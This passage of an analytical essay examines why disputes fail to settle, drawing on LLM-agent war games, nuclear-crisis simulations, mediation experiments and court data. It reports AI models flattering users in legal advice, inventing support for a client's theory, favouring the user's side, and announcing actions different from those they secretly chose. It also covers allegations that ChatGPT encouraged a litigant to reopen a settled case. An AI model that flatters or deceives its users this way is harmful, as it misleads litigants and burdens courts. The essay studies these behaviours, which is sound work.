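Mutual optimism cannot explain these wars, because the outcome of the game depends only on what the agents choose, so an agent cannot overrate its chances in a fight. It only has to guess whether the other will attack, and in a single period attacking is better either way. If the other agent does nothing, attacking gives the best outcome instead of the second best, and if the other attacks, attacking too gives the third best instead of the worst. The only reason to hold back is the prospect of further peaceful periods.

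Fear of being attacked first is a plausible explanation for the attacks in this design. In its private reasoning, GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Yet in 25 of the 52 wars between two agents that exchanged no messages, one agent attacked and the other did nothing. If the attackers in those games acted out of fear, they were too pessimistic about the other side's intentions. This mistake differs from mutual optimism, which leads litigants to go to trial because they expect too much from it.

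Temptation fits the results too, since attacking a passive opponent is the best outcome on the list. The agents' written reasoning doesn't settle the question. In the two-agent game without messages, Chupilkin classified 28% of the entries as precautionary and 51% as attempts at cooperation. But about five in six entries came from games without a war, because a peaceful game produced twenty entries and a war in the first period produced two. A better test would make mutual peace the best outcome. Agents would then gain nothing by attacking a peaceful opponent, and fear would be the main remaining reason to attack.

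Games with messages had a lower war rate, probably mostly because the agents knew they would be able to talk later. Of the 34 wars in these games, 33 began in the first period, before either agent could read anything the other had written, so the messages themselves could not have caused or prevented those wars. In some games that got past the first period without war, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one round ahead, but this ran into the commitment problem because the rules could not enforce such a promise.

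The models differed greatly even with the same prompt and payoffs. In the two-agent game without messages, GPT-5's games ended in war 95% of the time, while Sonnet's never did. But when the agents knew there were ten periods, all of Sonnet's games ended in war. Several models reasoned that both agents should attack in the last period because there is no future peace to protect, which leaves nothing to protect in the ninth period either, and so on back to the first.

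### Nuclear crises with a deadline

Deadlines also had a large effect in a more elaborate simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model predicted its rival's next action and stated its confidence in the prediction. It then announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and no model ever chose any of the eight that involved giving something up.

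A leader that accurately judged its chances to be poor could still see no benefit in conceding a little, because every game ended with a winner and a loser, and a concession brought no binding promise in return. In some scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would damage their alliances. The absence of concessions therefore doesn't show that the models were stubbornly optimistic.

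The models forecast their rival's next move, not who would win. Payne scored actions on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' aggression by an average of 43 points. Claude was close to unbiased, overestimating aggression by 6 points, and Gemini overestimated it by 55. Payne also reports an "optimism bias" of 135 to 179 points for all three models, but that figure averages only the turns on which a model underestimated its rival, so even an unbiased forecaster would have a positive score.

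GPT-5.2 was the most hopeful about its rivals' restraint and, when there was no deadline, the most restrained model. It lost all four of those games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, often by escalating sharply near the end. A player that is certain to lose when time runs out has little reason to avoid a huge risk, even one it knows will probably fail. The games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

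Overconfidence did seem to matter in individual games. On turn 11 of a 12-turn crisis, Claude held most of the disputed territory, described itself as "close to total victory" and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had recognised that GPT-5.2 might be desperate but predicted a smaller escalation. Claude clearly overrated its position, but the game doesn't show that GPT-5.2 did too, or that they missed a deal.

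### Agents told to compete

Changing only the agents' instructions can make almost every negotiation fail when almost all would otherwise succeed. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) based its simulations on 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. The language model DeepSeek-V3 played the parties and a mediator. The mediator proposed a solution, everyone discussed it for up to five rounds, and the mediator then made a final proposal. A mediation succeeded only if every party accepted.

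The researchers assigned some parties one of five conflict-handling styles from a standard questionnaire. A competing party put its own interests first and tried to dominate, while a compromising party looked for a middle ground. When the parties had no assigned style, 82% of mediations succeeded.

| Assigned style | Success when one party had it | Success when all parties had it |
|---|---|---|
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
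| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% |

In a further test on 100 disputes, compromising parties succeeded 99% of the time and competing parties 8%. These rates barely changed, to 98% and 9%, when the parties could change their style during the talks. A second model, GLM-4-Plus, showed a similar contrast (87% against 18%), but its competing parties succeeded 44% of the time when they could change style.

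The parties' negotiating style often mattered more than the dispute itself. When Chen and colleagues rewrote the 100 case files to add a conflict over scarce resources, the success rate for parties with no assigned style fell from 92% to 55%. Parties assigned a collaborating style still settled 90% of these harder disputes, while those assigned a competing style settled 1%.

A firm that tells its agent to be tough could therefore cause an impasse even if the agent forecasts the verdict accurately. The instruction might also change the forecast, if an agent told to compete reads the file as more favorable to its own side. Chen and colleagues did not ask the parties how likely they were to win in court, so their results fit both explanations. Researchers could separate the two by giving every agent the same forecast and varying only its style, so that any difference in agreement would come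 from the style. They could also keep the style fixed and vary the forecast.

No trial followed a failed mediation, and the final question to each party did not require it to compare the proposal with a trial. DeepSeek-V3 rated each dispute's "litigation risk" from the transcript on a five-level scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 100. The average was 64 when all parties competed and 19 when all compromised. These ratings agreed fairly well with those of legal experts who read the same simulated talks. But they estimate how likely a dispute is to reach court, not whether either party overrated its chances there.

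### Acting on a stated probability

No published experiment appears to have asked agents to estimate their chance of winning and then let them choose between a settlement and a costly contest. The nearest recent test, *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026), has no settlement option. It used a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece, and a player wins by capturing the enemy piece that holds that role. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where that piece was.

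Over 80 games against a simple chess program, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces it had rated at least 50% likely to be the royal one, and was right once. A model with accurate probabilities would have been right at least 31 times on average. Part of the problem may be that the model didn't account for pieces within reach of capture being less likely than others to be the royal one. Flash-Lite is also a small model, and it did worst of 15 in a separate calibration test that Joshi cites. Four other model set-ups showed the same pattern less strongly.

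The result suggests that a negotiating agent's forecasts may look reasonable across all its cases and still be badly wrong in the cases where it is confident enough to act. A firm whose agent rejects settlements only when it is confident of winning would go to trial in those cases.

Joshi also describes other researchers' finding that models often act against their stated confidence, for example when betting on prediction markets. Researchers therefore need to record both the forecast and the choice that follows it.

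A war game like Ricci's could do this with different payoffs. Suppose the winner of a fight gets 100 points, each side loses 15 points by fighting, and the two sides can instead agree to split the 100 points. A player that estimates its chance of winning at 65% or less should accept an even split. Each player would privately state this estimate before any offers are made.

The researchers should play out every match for their own records, even when the players settle. Otherwise the players who fought would look overconfident for the same reason litigants at trial do. The researchers could also tell a second group of players how often each model had beaten the other in earlier matches. If that group settled more often, inaccurate forecasts probably caused some of the first group's fights.

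## Are chatbots making real lawsuits harder to settle?

People deciding whether to settle a lawsuit already ask chatbots what their case is worth. They still make the decision themselves, but they may base it on the chatbot's forecast. A chatbot that makes its user too hopeful widens the gap between the two sides' forecasts. If a chatbot makes suing cheaper, the parties save less by settling, so a smaller gap is enough to send them to trial.

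### What lawyers and judges report

The evidence on forecasts is mostly lawyers' accounts of their clients. In Axios' *AI legal advice is driving lawyers bananas* (2026), Dave Jochnowitz, a partner at the law firm Outten & Golden, complains that ChatGPT tells clients "You got a killer case". S. Randall Hood, a personal injury lawyer in South Carolina, adds that clients then stop believing their lawyers. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) gives this some experimental support. It found that people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's.

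In *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*, Kim (2026) interviewed Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who often sees people without lawyers get bad advice from ChatGPT about the value of their case during settlement talks. One plaintiff, who had slipped and fallen in a store, asked for $700,000, far more than the case was worth. Goddard asked whether the figure came from ChatGPT, explained the law and suggested a lower amount. Kim does not report whether the case settled, but overestimating the award can prevent a deal, just as overestimating the chance of winning can.

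Employers' lawyers also report inflated demands. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), Kristin White of Fisher Phillips, which defends employers, says that plaintiffs who sue without a lawyer ("pro se") ask for larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over evidence. She suspects that most of the pro se plaintiffs her office faces use AI. Minh Vu of Seyfarth Shaw said that AI can invent precedents that convince such plaintiffs their position is strong. The Economist's *The rise of vibe lawyering* reports that chatbots often urge people not to settle and overstate their chances.

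The most detailed account is an accusation in a lawsuit. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and later doubted the terms. Her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen the case. According to Nippon's complaint, as described in Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, she asked ChatGPT whether he was gaslighting her, and its answer confirmed her suspicion. Product Law Perspective's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation* (2026) adds that ChatGPT allegedly helped her draft motions to reopen the case and produced over 60 filings after a judge refused. Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for practicing law without a license, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. This is one side's account of one case, but if it is right, a chatbot can lead someone to contest a settlement they had already accepted.

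Most of these witnesses have an interest in the matter. Lawyers compete with chatbots for their clients' trust, and defense firms sell their services to companies that fear these lawsuits. Goddard has less reason to exaggerate, since she favors using AI in the courts, as she explained in Everlaw's *Bringing Generative AI to the Judiciary with Judge Allison Goddard*. But she sees only cases that have been filed. Someone who learns from a chatbot that their case is weak may never file it, and no judge or defense lawyer will hear about it. These observers also can't know what the same plaintiffs would have demanded without a chatbot, since people without lawyers presumably overvalued their cases before 2022 too.

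### One case, two users

A better test, like the proposed rerun of the motorcycle experiment, would have a chatbot value the same slip-and-fall case for both the customer and the store. *DLawBench* (2026) comes close. It tests models in simulated legal consultations and checks their advice against the court record as well as the client's account. Models acting as lawyers sometimes accepted the client's account untested and then used their legal knowledge to support it. Some invented support for a theory that favored the client. This resembles what Christian and Mazor found when they changed only the label on each party's account, and it could explain the "killer case" advice. *DLawBench* doesn't measure how many dollars or percentage points the error adds to a forecast.

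A chatbot can also mislead its user without flattering them, because it usually gets only one side's account. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) cites an earlier study in which lawyers were frustrated that chatbots recommended next steps without facts that could change the analysis. The customer in the slip-and-fall case may not know that the store's camera recorded a warning sign beside the spill. A neutral lawyer who took the customer's account at face value would overrate the case too. Showing the chatbot the store's evidence might correct this error, but making it less flattering wouldn't.

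### What cheaper lawsuits do to the bargaining range

In *AI and the law*, Thompson (2024) illustrates the argument about costs with a hypothetical dispute between Quincy, who wants compensation after his van explodes, and Genevieve, the dealer who sold it to him. Thompson assumes that AI makes trial lawyers more productive and therefore cheaper for both sides. The least Quincy would accept to settle rises because a trial would cost him less, and the most Genevieve would pay falls for the same reason. The bargaining range shrinks, although neither has changed their mind about who would win.

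The two sides can settle only if the gap between their forecasts is no larger than the total cost of a trial divided by the sum at stake. Halving the cost halves that limit, as the table shows for a $100,000 claim. Each pair of forecasts lists the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins, then the defendant's.

| Trial cost per side | Largest gap that allows a settlement | Range with forecasts of 55% and 45% | Range with forecasts of 60% and 40% |
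|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 30 points | $40,000 to $60,000 | $45,000 to $55,000 |
| $7,500 | 15 points | $47,500 to $52,500 | none |
| $3,750 | 7.5 points | none | none |

When trials cost less, biases that used to be harmless can prevent a settlement. Spamann's law students were about 13 percentage points apart, which leaves a settlement range $17,000 wide when a trial costs each side $15,000, but only $2,000 wide when it costs $7,500. If the loser pays both sides' fees, halving the costs lowers the gap that rules out settlement from about 23 points to 13. Thompson likewise concludes that AI would lead to more trials under either fee rule.

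Halving is only an illustration. Thompson cites a 2023 study by Choi and colleagues in which AI sped up legal tasks by 12% to 32%. If fees fell by the same percentages, the threshold in the example would drop from 30 points to between 20 and 26. A person who replaces a lawyer with a chatbot would save much more.

Thompson expects litigation to increase mainly in cases like accidents, where the injured person usually has no contract with whoever injured them. AI also makes detailed contracts cheaper to write, and these settle in advance some questions that people would otherwise take to court. In contract and property disputes, this could offset the effect of cheaper trials.

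### When only one side's costs fall

Defense lawyers' reports conflict with Thompson's assumption that both sides save money. White estimates that a case against a self-represented plaintiff costs 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim. Vu's team received replies to its filings within an hour from people who didn't worry about the cost or time of continuing.

Suppose a chatbot cuts the plaintiff's trial costs from $15,000 to $1,000 while the defendant's rise by 15%, to $17,250. The total falls to $18,250, so the threshold drops from 30 points to about 18. If both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50%, the bargaining range moves from between $35,000 and $65,000 to between $49,000 and $67,250. The plaintiff can sensibly hold out for more, and the defendant should be willing to pay slightly more, even though neither side's forecast has changed.

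Larger demands therefore don't prove overconfidence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *AI-Generated Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (2026) warns businesses that quick, citation-heavy filings without a sound basis are increasing defense costs and the pressure to settle. Fisher Phillips' *The ChatGPT Plaintiff* describes a self-represented plaintiff who filed a memorandum of more than 40 pages with hundreds of pages of evidence. The judge persuaded the plaintiff to settle, which spared the employer the cost of a reply, but the firm considered the amount far from normal for such a case. This seems to be an example of an expensive settlement rather than a failure to settle.

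Thompson's model predicts that a claim never reaches trial if the plaintiff knows it is worthless. Such a plaintiff may file in the hope that the defendant would rather pay than hire a lawyer, but will drop the case if the defendant fights. AI could make these suits more or less common, depending on whether the cost of filing or the cost of defending falls faster. But a plaintiff who believes a chatbot's assurance that a worthless claim is strong has no reason to drop it, and can afford to continue if costs are low.

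### What federal court records show

The best data on these lawsuits come from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), which covers more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. People represented themselves in about 11% of cases for almost two decades, but the share rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of cases with a self-represented party rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, almost entirely because more plaintiffs sued without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports a similar rise among plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%.

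The increase in self-representation came mostly in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the early work is writing a clear account of what happened. There was almost no increase in areas that need sustained expertise, such as patent law. One would expect this pattern if chatbots had made complaints easier to write.

Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, through a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023. The flagged share rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and contains too few from people without lawyers, so 18% is not the share of self-represented plaintiffs who use AI. The detector also can't determine whether a complaint's author asked a chatbot what settlement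 to accept.

Shah and Levy do not claim to prove that AI caused the rise in self-representation. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts suggests that growing consumer debt could also have brought more people to court. He notes that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, long before chatbots.

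The paper's only direct measure of settlement covers self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. About 20% of these settled before the spread of AI and 23% afterwards, and the number of settlements rose from roughly 390 to over 900 a quarter. Judges dismissed about 60% of the cases before and 63% afterwards, and clear wins for the self-represented side stayed below 1%. Cases took about as long to resolve as they had before the pandemic.

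If chatbots were persuading large numbers of plaintiffs to refuse reasonable offers, the share of cases that settled should have fallen, other things being equal. The small rise is evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one. The 180-day limit excludes settlements reached shortly before trial, which is when most of the Arizona cases in Williams's study settled. The records also omit disputes settled without a lawsuit. If a chatbot leads a worker to reject an employer's private offer, and the worker sues and settles three months later, the court records would show one more settlement even though the advice delayed the deal and wasted money.

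The mix of cases has changed as well. In Vermont, self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year, because immigration applicants shared instructions online for using AI to sue over delays. They wanted the government to decide their applications, so there was no sum of money to split. Vermont is too small to change the national figures much, but similar shifts elsewhere could change the settlement rate even if litigants' forecasts of how their cases would end stayed the same.

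The records also cast doubt on how much money AI is saving. By the second quarter of 2025, the average self-represented case generated 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in its first 180 days, up 38% from 16.9 before AI. The increase was 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers. If litigants respond to cheaper drafting by filing more, the total cost of a case may hardly fall, and the threshold for settlement would hardly move. But litigants would still lose the money they spend on extra filings before settling.

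According to Law360, Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami found that judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints with signs of AI text, compared with 53.6% of the others. Cohen-Sasson attributes this to AI removing two filters on weak claims, the labor of drafting a complaint and the lawyer who warns that it will fail. The comparison doesn't establish that chatbots made anyone overconfident, because people whose cases were too weak to interest a lawyer may have been the most likely to use AI.

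### Could better advice make settlement easier?

Without a chatbot's forecast, someone who can't afford a lawyer may have to guess how their case will turn out. A chatbot that explained the law accurately could lower unrealistic hopes, and Thompson notes that AI predictions of verdicts could change how optimistic the parties are. So far, there are more complaints about chatbots than evidence that they already help in this way. Futurism's *Pro Se Can You See* mentions Staci Dennett, a business owner in New Mexico who used AI to negotiate a settlement of an unpaid debt. It also describes Lynn White, a tenant who lost a jury trial over her eviction. She then won on appeal with the help of ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity, so a chatbot that encouraged her to continue was not necessarily overrating her case.

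Chatbots may also help the other side forecast the outcome. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she generally understands self-represented people's arguments better when they have used AI, despite the errors and invented citations. A defendant who can follow the complaint is less likely to dismiss a strong claim as nonsense.

Better advice will sometimes raise a plaintiff's demands. Suppose a worker with a $100,000 claim and trial costs of $15,000 thinks the chance of winning is 20%, when a neutral lawyer would say 50%. The worker would settle for as little as $5,000. After accurate advice, the minimum rises to $35,000. The employer's lawyer would think a chatbot had emboldened the worker, but an employer with the same costs and an accurate forecast would pay up to $65,000, so the two could still settle.

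## What brings the two sides' forecasts closer together?

People forecast more realistically when they have to write down what is wrong with their own case. Babcock and colleagues showed this in their 1997 experiment, in which 49 pairs of business students negotiated the motorcycle case for points toward a course grade. In 23 pairs, both students read a warning that litigants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and then get a worse ruling than they expected. The students then had to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the judge's award. The other 26 pairs guessed without making a list.

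| | No list | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's forecast minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Combined legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Fees rose with every failed bid, so a $21,783 gap between the forecasts left a bargaining range only at the first three bids, while a $4,676 gap still left one at the fifth.

The percentages are based on nine failures against one, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller. The list may also have done more than change forecasts, because pairs with a larger gap took longer to settle only among students who made no list. Perhaps thinking about how they could lose also made people more willing to compromise.

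In an earlier experiment by the same team, telling people about the bias changed neither their forecasts nor the settlement rate. They expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Having people write an essay about the other side's point of view didn't work either, according to Scientific American's interview with Loewenstein. The interview describes the list of weaknesses more modestly, as having "helped a bit".

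### Asking a model why it might lose

Prasad and Nguyen tried something similar on language models. In one set of debates, they told each model to think through why it would win but also to "explicitly consider why your opponent could win". Average confidence rose by only 3 percentage points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 10 or 11 points in most of their other debates. Confidence rose more, by 5.7 points from 71%, with a prompt based on taking a third person's perspective.

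The better prompt stopped most of the rise but did not make the models' forecasts realistic. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 70%, the forecast gap is 2 × 0.70 − 1, or 0.40. The $100,000 lawsuit with trial costs of $15,000 a side can settle only if the gap is no more than 0.30. Even the models' opening forecasts of 67% were slightly too high for that, since they give a gap of 0.34.

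Listing weaknesses reduced the students' gap by almost four-fifths, while the prompt reduced the models' final gap by about a fifth compared with copies that debated under the ordinary instructions. One possible reason for the difference is that the students listed only weaknesses, while the models also had to think of reasons they would win. Another is that the models kept arguing their side between forecasts. Researchers could test both explanations by having a model list its weaknesses and forecast the result before it argues.

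### Would a principal want a more realistic agent?

A more realistic agent will accept less, which can cost its principal money. Suppose a neutral lawyer would give each side of the lawsuit a 50% chance of winning. The plaintiff's agent first estimates its chance at 70%, so its minimum settlement is $55,000. After listing the weaknesses in its case, it lowers its estimate to 50% and its minimum to $35,000.

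If the defendant's agent still gives the plaintiff only a 30% chance of winning, it will pay up to $45,000. Because the plaintiff's agent has corrected its own forecast, a deal is now possible, and splitting the difference gives $40,000. That is $5,000 more than the plaintiff could expect from a trial. The defendant saves $25,000, even though its agent is still wrong, because a trial would cost it $65,000 on average.

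If the defendant's agent was realistic from the start, it would pay up to $65,000, and the two sides could have settled without correction. Splitting the difference would have given the plaintiff $60,000 when its agent was too hopeful, but gives it only $50,000 after the correction. A principal who expects to settle anyway may therefore prefer an overconfident agent, just as uninformed buyers and sellers did well with overly hopeful opening offers.

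The principal can avoid much of this problem by separating the forecast from the opening demand. An agent that estimates a trial is worth $35,000 can still ask for $60,000, as long as it doesn't walk away from an offer of $45,000. A human negotiator may find it hard to argue for a figure without starting to believe in it, but a firm can assign forecasting and bargaining to different copies of a model. One copy would study the weaknesses of the case and calculate the minimum acceptable offer, and the other would receive only that minimum and bargain.

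This would also keep the other side from seeing the list of weaknesses. The students in the 1997 experiment never showed their lists to their opponents, and Babcock and colleagues suggest that courts could use private lists at pretrial conferences or in mediation. A negotiating agent with such a list in its instructions might reveal it, as the bicycle buyer's agent revealed its budget.

### A forecast from a copy that doesn't know its side

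An agent can have its forecast made by a copy of itself that doesn't know which side it is working for. Christian and Mazor call this *self-blinding*. Instructions alone had not stopped their models from favoring the user's side of a dispute, so they replaced "my side" and "their side" with neutral labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", and gave the dispute to a fresh copy of the model that had seen nothing else. They then showed the blind copy's verdict to the original model, which still knew who the user was, and asked it to decide.

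The models usually followed the blind verdict, and their remaining bias toward the user was much smaller than under any of the instructions alone. But they followed the verdict more often when it favored the user. GPT-4.1 followed it 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't, and the figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 94% and 89%. Christian and Mazor take this as evidence that the models were sometimes knowingly siding with the user. A firm can avoid this bias by using the blind copy's forecast without letting the advocate overrule it.

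The copy has to be fresh because models are bad at ignoring information they have already seen. In another part of the study, models made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Telling them to answer as if they didn't know the person's race and gender moved their answers further from the ones they gave when those details were removed. For GPT-4.1, the average difference in log-odds rose from 3.85 without the instruction to 9.24 with it. The difference was still 7.25 when the same conversation included a version without these details and the model was told to consider only that version.

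The firm also has to build the blind step into its system. GPT-4.1 and Qwen could send questions to a fresh copy of themselves at any time, but they seldom did so in the disputes, and when they did, they often left out information the copy needed.

Self-blinding has not been tested on verdict forecasts, and removing the labels from a real case file may not be enough. A file full of one firm's internal emails reveals which side it came from. If an advocate wrote the summary, the blind copy will read a slanted account without being told it is slanted. The two sides' copies would also see different confidential documents, so some honest disagreement would remain.

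Most principals should want a blind forecast, since they can keep it private and it takes only some extra computing. But a user who has been told by a chatbot that their case is a winner may be reluctant to pay for a second, less flattering answer.

### A neutral forecast for both sides

A direct way to try to narrow the gap is to give both sides the same forecast. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, tested this in Mexico City's labor court, where most plaintiffs are dismissed workers seeking severance pay. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to far more than 100%. The researchers trained a statistical model on 5,000 finished cases and gave the parties in randomly chosen cases a prediction of how their case would end.

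The prediction increased same-day settlements by 75%. More than three years later, the gap in settlements between cases with and without predictions was about the same size, so the prediction had led to some settlements that would not otherwise have happened. The typical worker also ended up better off.

The prediction worked only when the worker was at the hearing, which suggests that lawyers who attended alone didn't pass it on. Private lawyers in this court usually take 30% of what the worker recovers, plus a fee of about $100 for filing the case. A lawyer with many clients can wait and gamble on each case, while a worker who has just lost a job often can't. Attendance wasn't randomly assigned, so the workers who came may have differed in other ways. But when workers who had not yet hired a lawyer received predictions in a later phase, more of them settled before suing.

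An AI agent takes no share of the award, but one that tends to side with its client could also fail to pass on bad news, so the principal should see the neutral forecast directly. The forecast should also cover what happens after the verdict. More than half of the workers who won in this court never collected anything, because employers hid assets or declared bankruptcy.

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, studied how well the outcomes of lawsuits can be forecast, using 102,721 civil cases from American federal and state courts. A language model extracted information from each filing, and a statistical model then predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The statistical model used only what was on the record at the time, and it was tested on later cases than those it was trained on.

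The model was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement, the most common outcome. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but it made such forecasts for only about one filing in twenty. Extra information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts in the clearer cases but made almost no difference in the hardest ones. Cases also did not become easier to predict as more documents arrived. Business, intellectual-property and property disputes were the least predictable, along with cases involving corporations, and firms might want agents to negotiate these kinds of disputes.

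Lera and colleagues conclude that shared forecasts could narrow the gap between the parties but would help least where the outcome is most uncertain. That is probably right in practice, because the parties are less likely to accept an uncertain forecast. If both sides of the $100,000 lawsuit did accept a forecast of 50%, they could settle for anything between $35,000 and $65,000, even though the forecast favors neither side. But while a forecast of 95% based on hundreds of similar cases is hard to dispute, each side can respond to a forecast of 50% by thinking that its own case is better than average.

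These forecasts also differ from what a negotiator needs because they include the chance of a settlement, while a reservation value depends on the chance of winning if the two sides don't settle. Some settlements appear in the records only as dismissals, which the researchers had to count as losses for the plaintiff.

The two sides are more likely to agree on a forecaster before either knows the result. A principal who has already seen the forecast will want to share it if it is favorable and will look for faults in the method if it is not. Even before the result is known, a party with strong secret evidence may refuse, because a forecast based on the public record would undervalue its case.

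### Mediators and confidential intermediaries

A mediator can challenge unrealistic demands and suggest terms that neither side has considered. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute with a customer over a basketball jersey. The customer, played by GPT-4o, wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Some disputes had no mediator, some had a human volunteer without professional training, and others had an AI mediator built on GPT-5.

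| Mediator | Disputes that ended without a deal |
|---|---|
| AI | 47.3% |
| None | 54.2% |
| Human | 58.0% |

Chance alone could easily produce differences this large. With 50 to 59 disputes in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reliably detecting a fall from 54% to 47% would take roughly 800 disputes per group.

The AI mediators proposed a trade-off at 38% of their opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators, and sellers' messages became less angry, fearful or sad after the AI spoke. When the two sides had different priorities, so that both could gain from a trade, disputes produced somewhat more total value with an AI mediator than with a human one, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The results don't show whether a mediator can reduce mutual optimism, because a seller who walked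 away got nothing and never had to forecast a court's ruling.

A mediator who is too agreeable could make optimism worse. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) had 38 students prepare for a dispute between roommates by talking privately to an AI or a professional mediator. About 37% of the AI's messages affirmed something the student had said, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages. Students who talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who talked to a person rated them as less important. The study is small, but the risk is clear if a mediator reassures each side separately. Bergen and Kraus then rewrote the prompts so that the AI questioned vague answers and asked how likely a hoped-for result was, which cut the share of affirming messages to 17%.

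An intermediary that keeps secrets can learn more than a mediator in an open conversation. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. After some pairs had reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately, promised confidentiality and proposed a revised contract. The revision replaced the original only if both accepted it, and both did in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75. The model added terms that the pairs had mostly ignored, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer.

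These participants rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 for people who had no intermediary. Part of the difference may come from the attention the first group received, since the other group was not interviewed.

People could be open because they already had a deal. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide this while the price is undecided, because the seller could charge more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can admit the deadline and ask for a quick transfer. A principal also has little to lose from this kind of intermediary, as long as it keeps what it learns to itself, because the principal can reject a bad proposal and keep the original deal.

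But two litigants with forecasts of 70% and 30% have no deal to improve. Before a deal, each still has a reason to mislead the intermediary. Even if both were honest, the intermediary would find no settlement that both would accept. It could tell them, without revealing either side's evidence, that their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 140%. This might lead both to reconsider, but each might instead conclude that the other is wrong.

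### Agreements that let both sides stay optimistic

Two parties who disagree about who will win may still agree on a cheaper way to find out. Suppose the two firms let an arbitrator decide the $100,000 claim from written documents instead of going to trial. The decision is binding, each side pays $2,000, and both expect the arbitrator to rule as the court would.

The plaintiff, who is 70% sure of winning, expects to receive $68,000 from arbitration after fees, compared with $55,000 from a trial. The defendant, who gives the plaintiff a 30% chance, expects arbitration to cost $32,000 and a trial to cost $45,000. Each therefore expects to be $13,000 better off with arbitration than with a trial, although no settlement would satisfy both.

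Both firms can prefer arbitration without changing their forecasts, however far apart those are, provided that each expects the same chance of winning as in the more expensive procedure. The plaintiff prefers arbitration if pJ − 2,000 is more than pJ − 15,000, which is always true because pJ cancels out. The same happens on the defendant's side. Whoever wins, the two firms spend $4,000 on fees instead of $30,000.

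The two sides can combine arbitration with a high-low agreement. In the table, the defendant then pays $80,000 if the plaintiff wins and $20,000 if the plaintiff loses.

| Way of ending the dispute | What the plaintiff expects to keep | What the defendant expects to pay | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | $55,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 |
| Settlement at $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | none |
| Trial with high-low limits | $47,000 | $53,000 | $30,000 |
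| Arbitration | $68,000 | $32,000 | $4,000 |
| Arbitration with high-low limits | $60,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 |

Both optimists expect to do $8,000 worse under the high-low agreement alone than in an ordinary trial, because it reduces the amount at stake in a case that each expects to win. They would sign it only if avoiding the risk of a total loss was worth at least that much to them. If the agreement is combined with arbitration, each side saves more in fees than it expects to lose from the lower stakes. Both would still prefer arbitration to a trial even if the limits were as narrow as $32,500 and $67,500, with only $35,000 depending on the decision.

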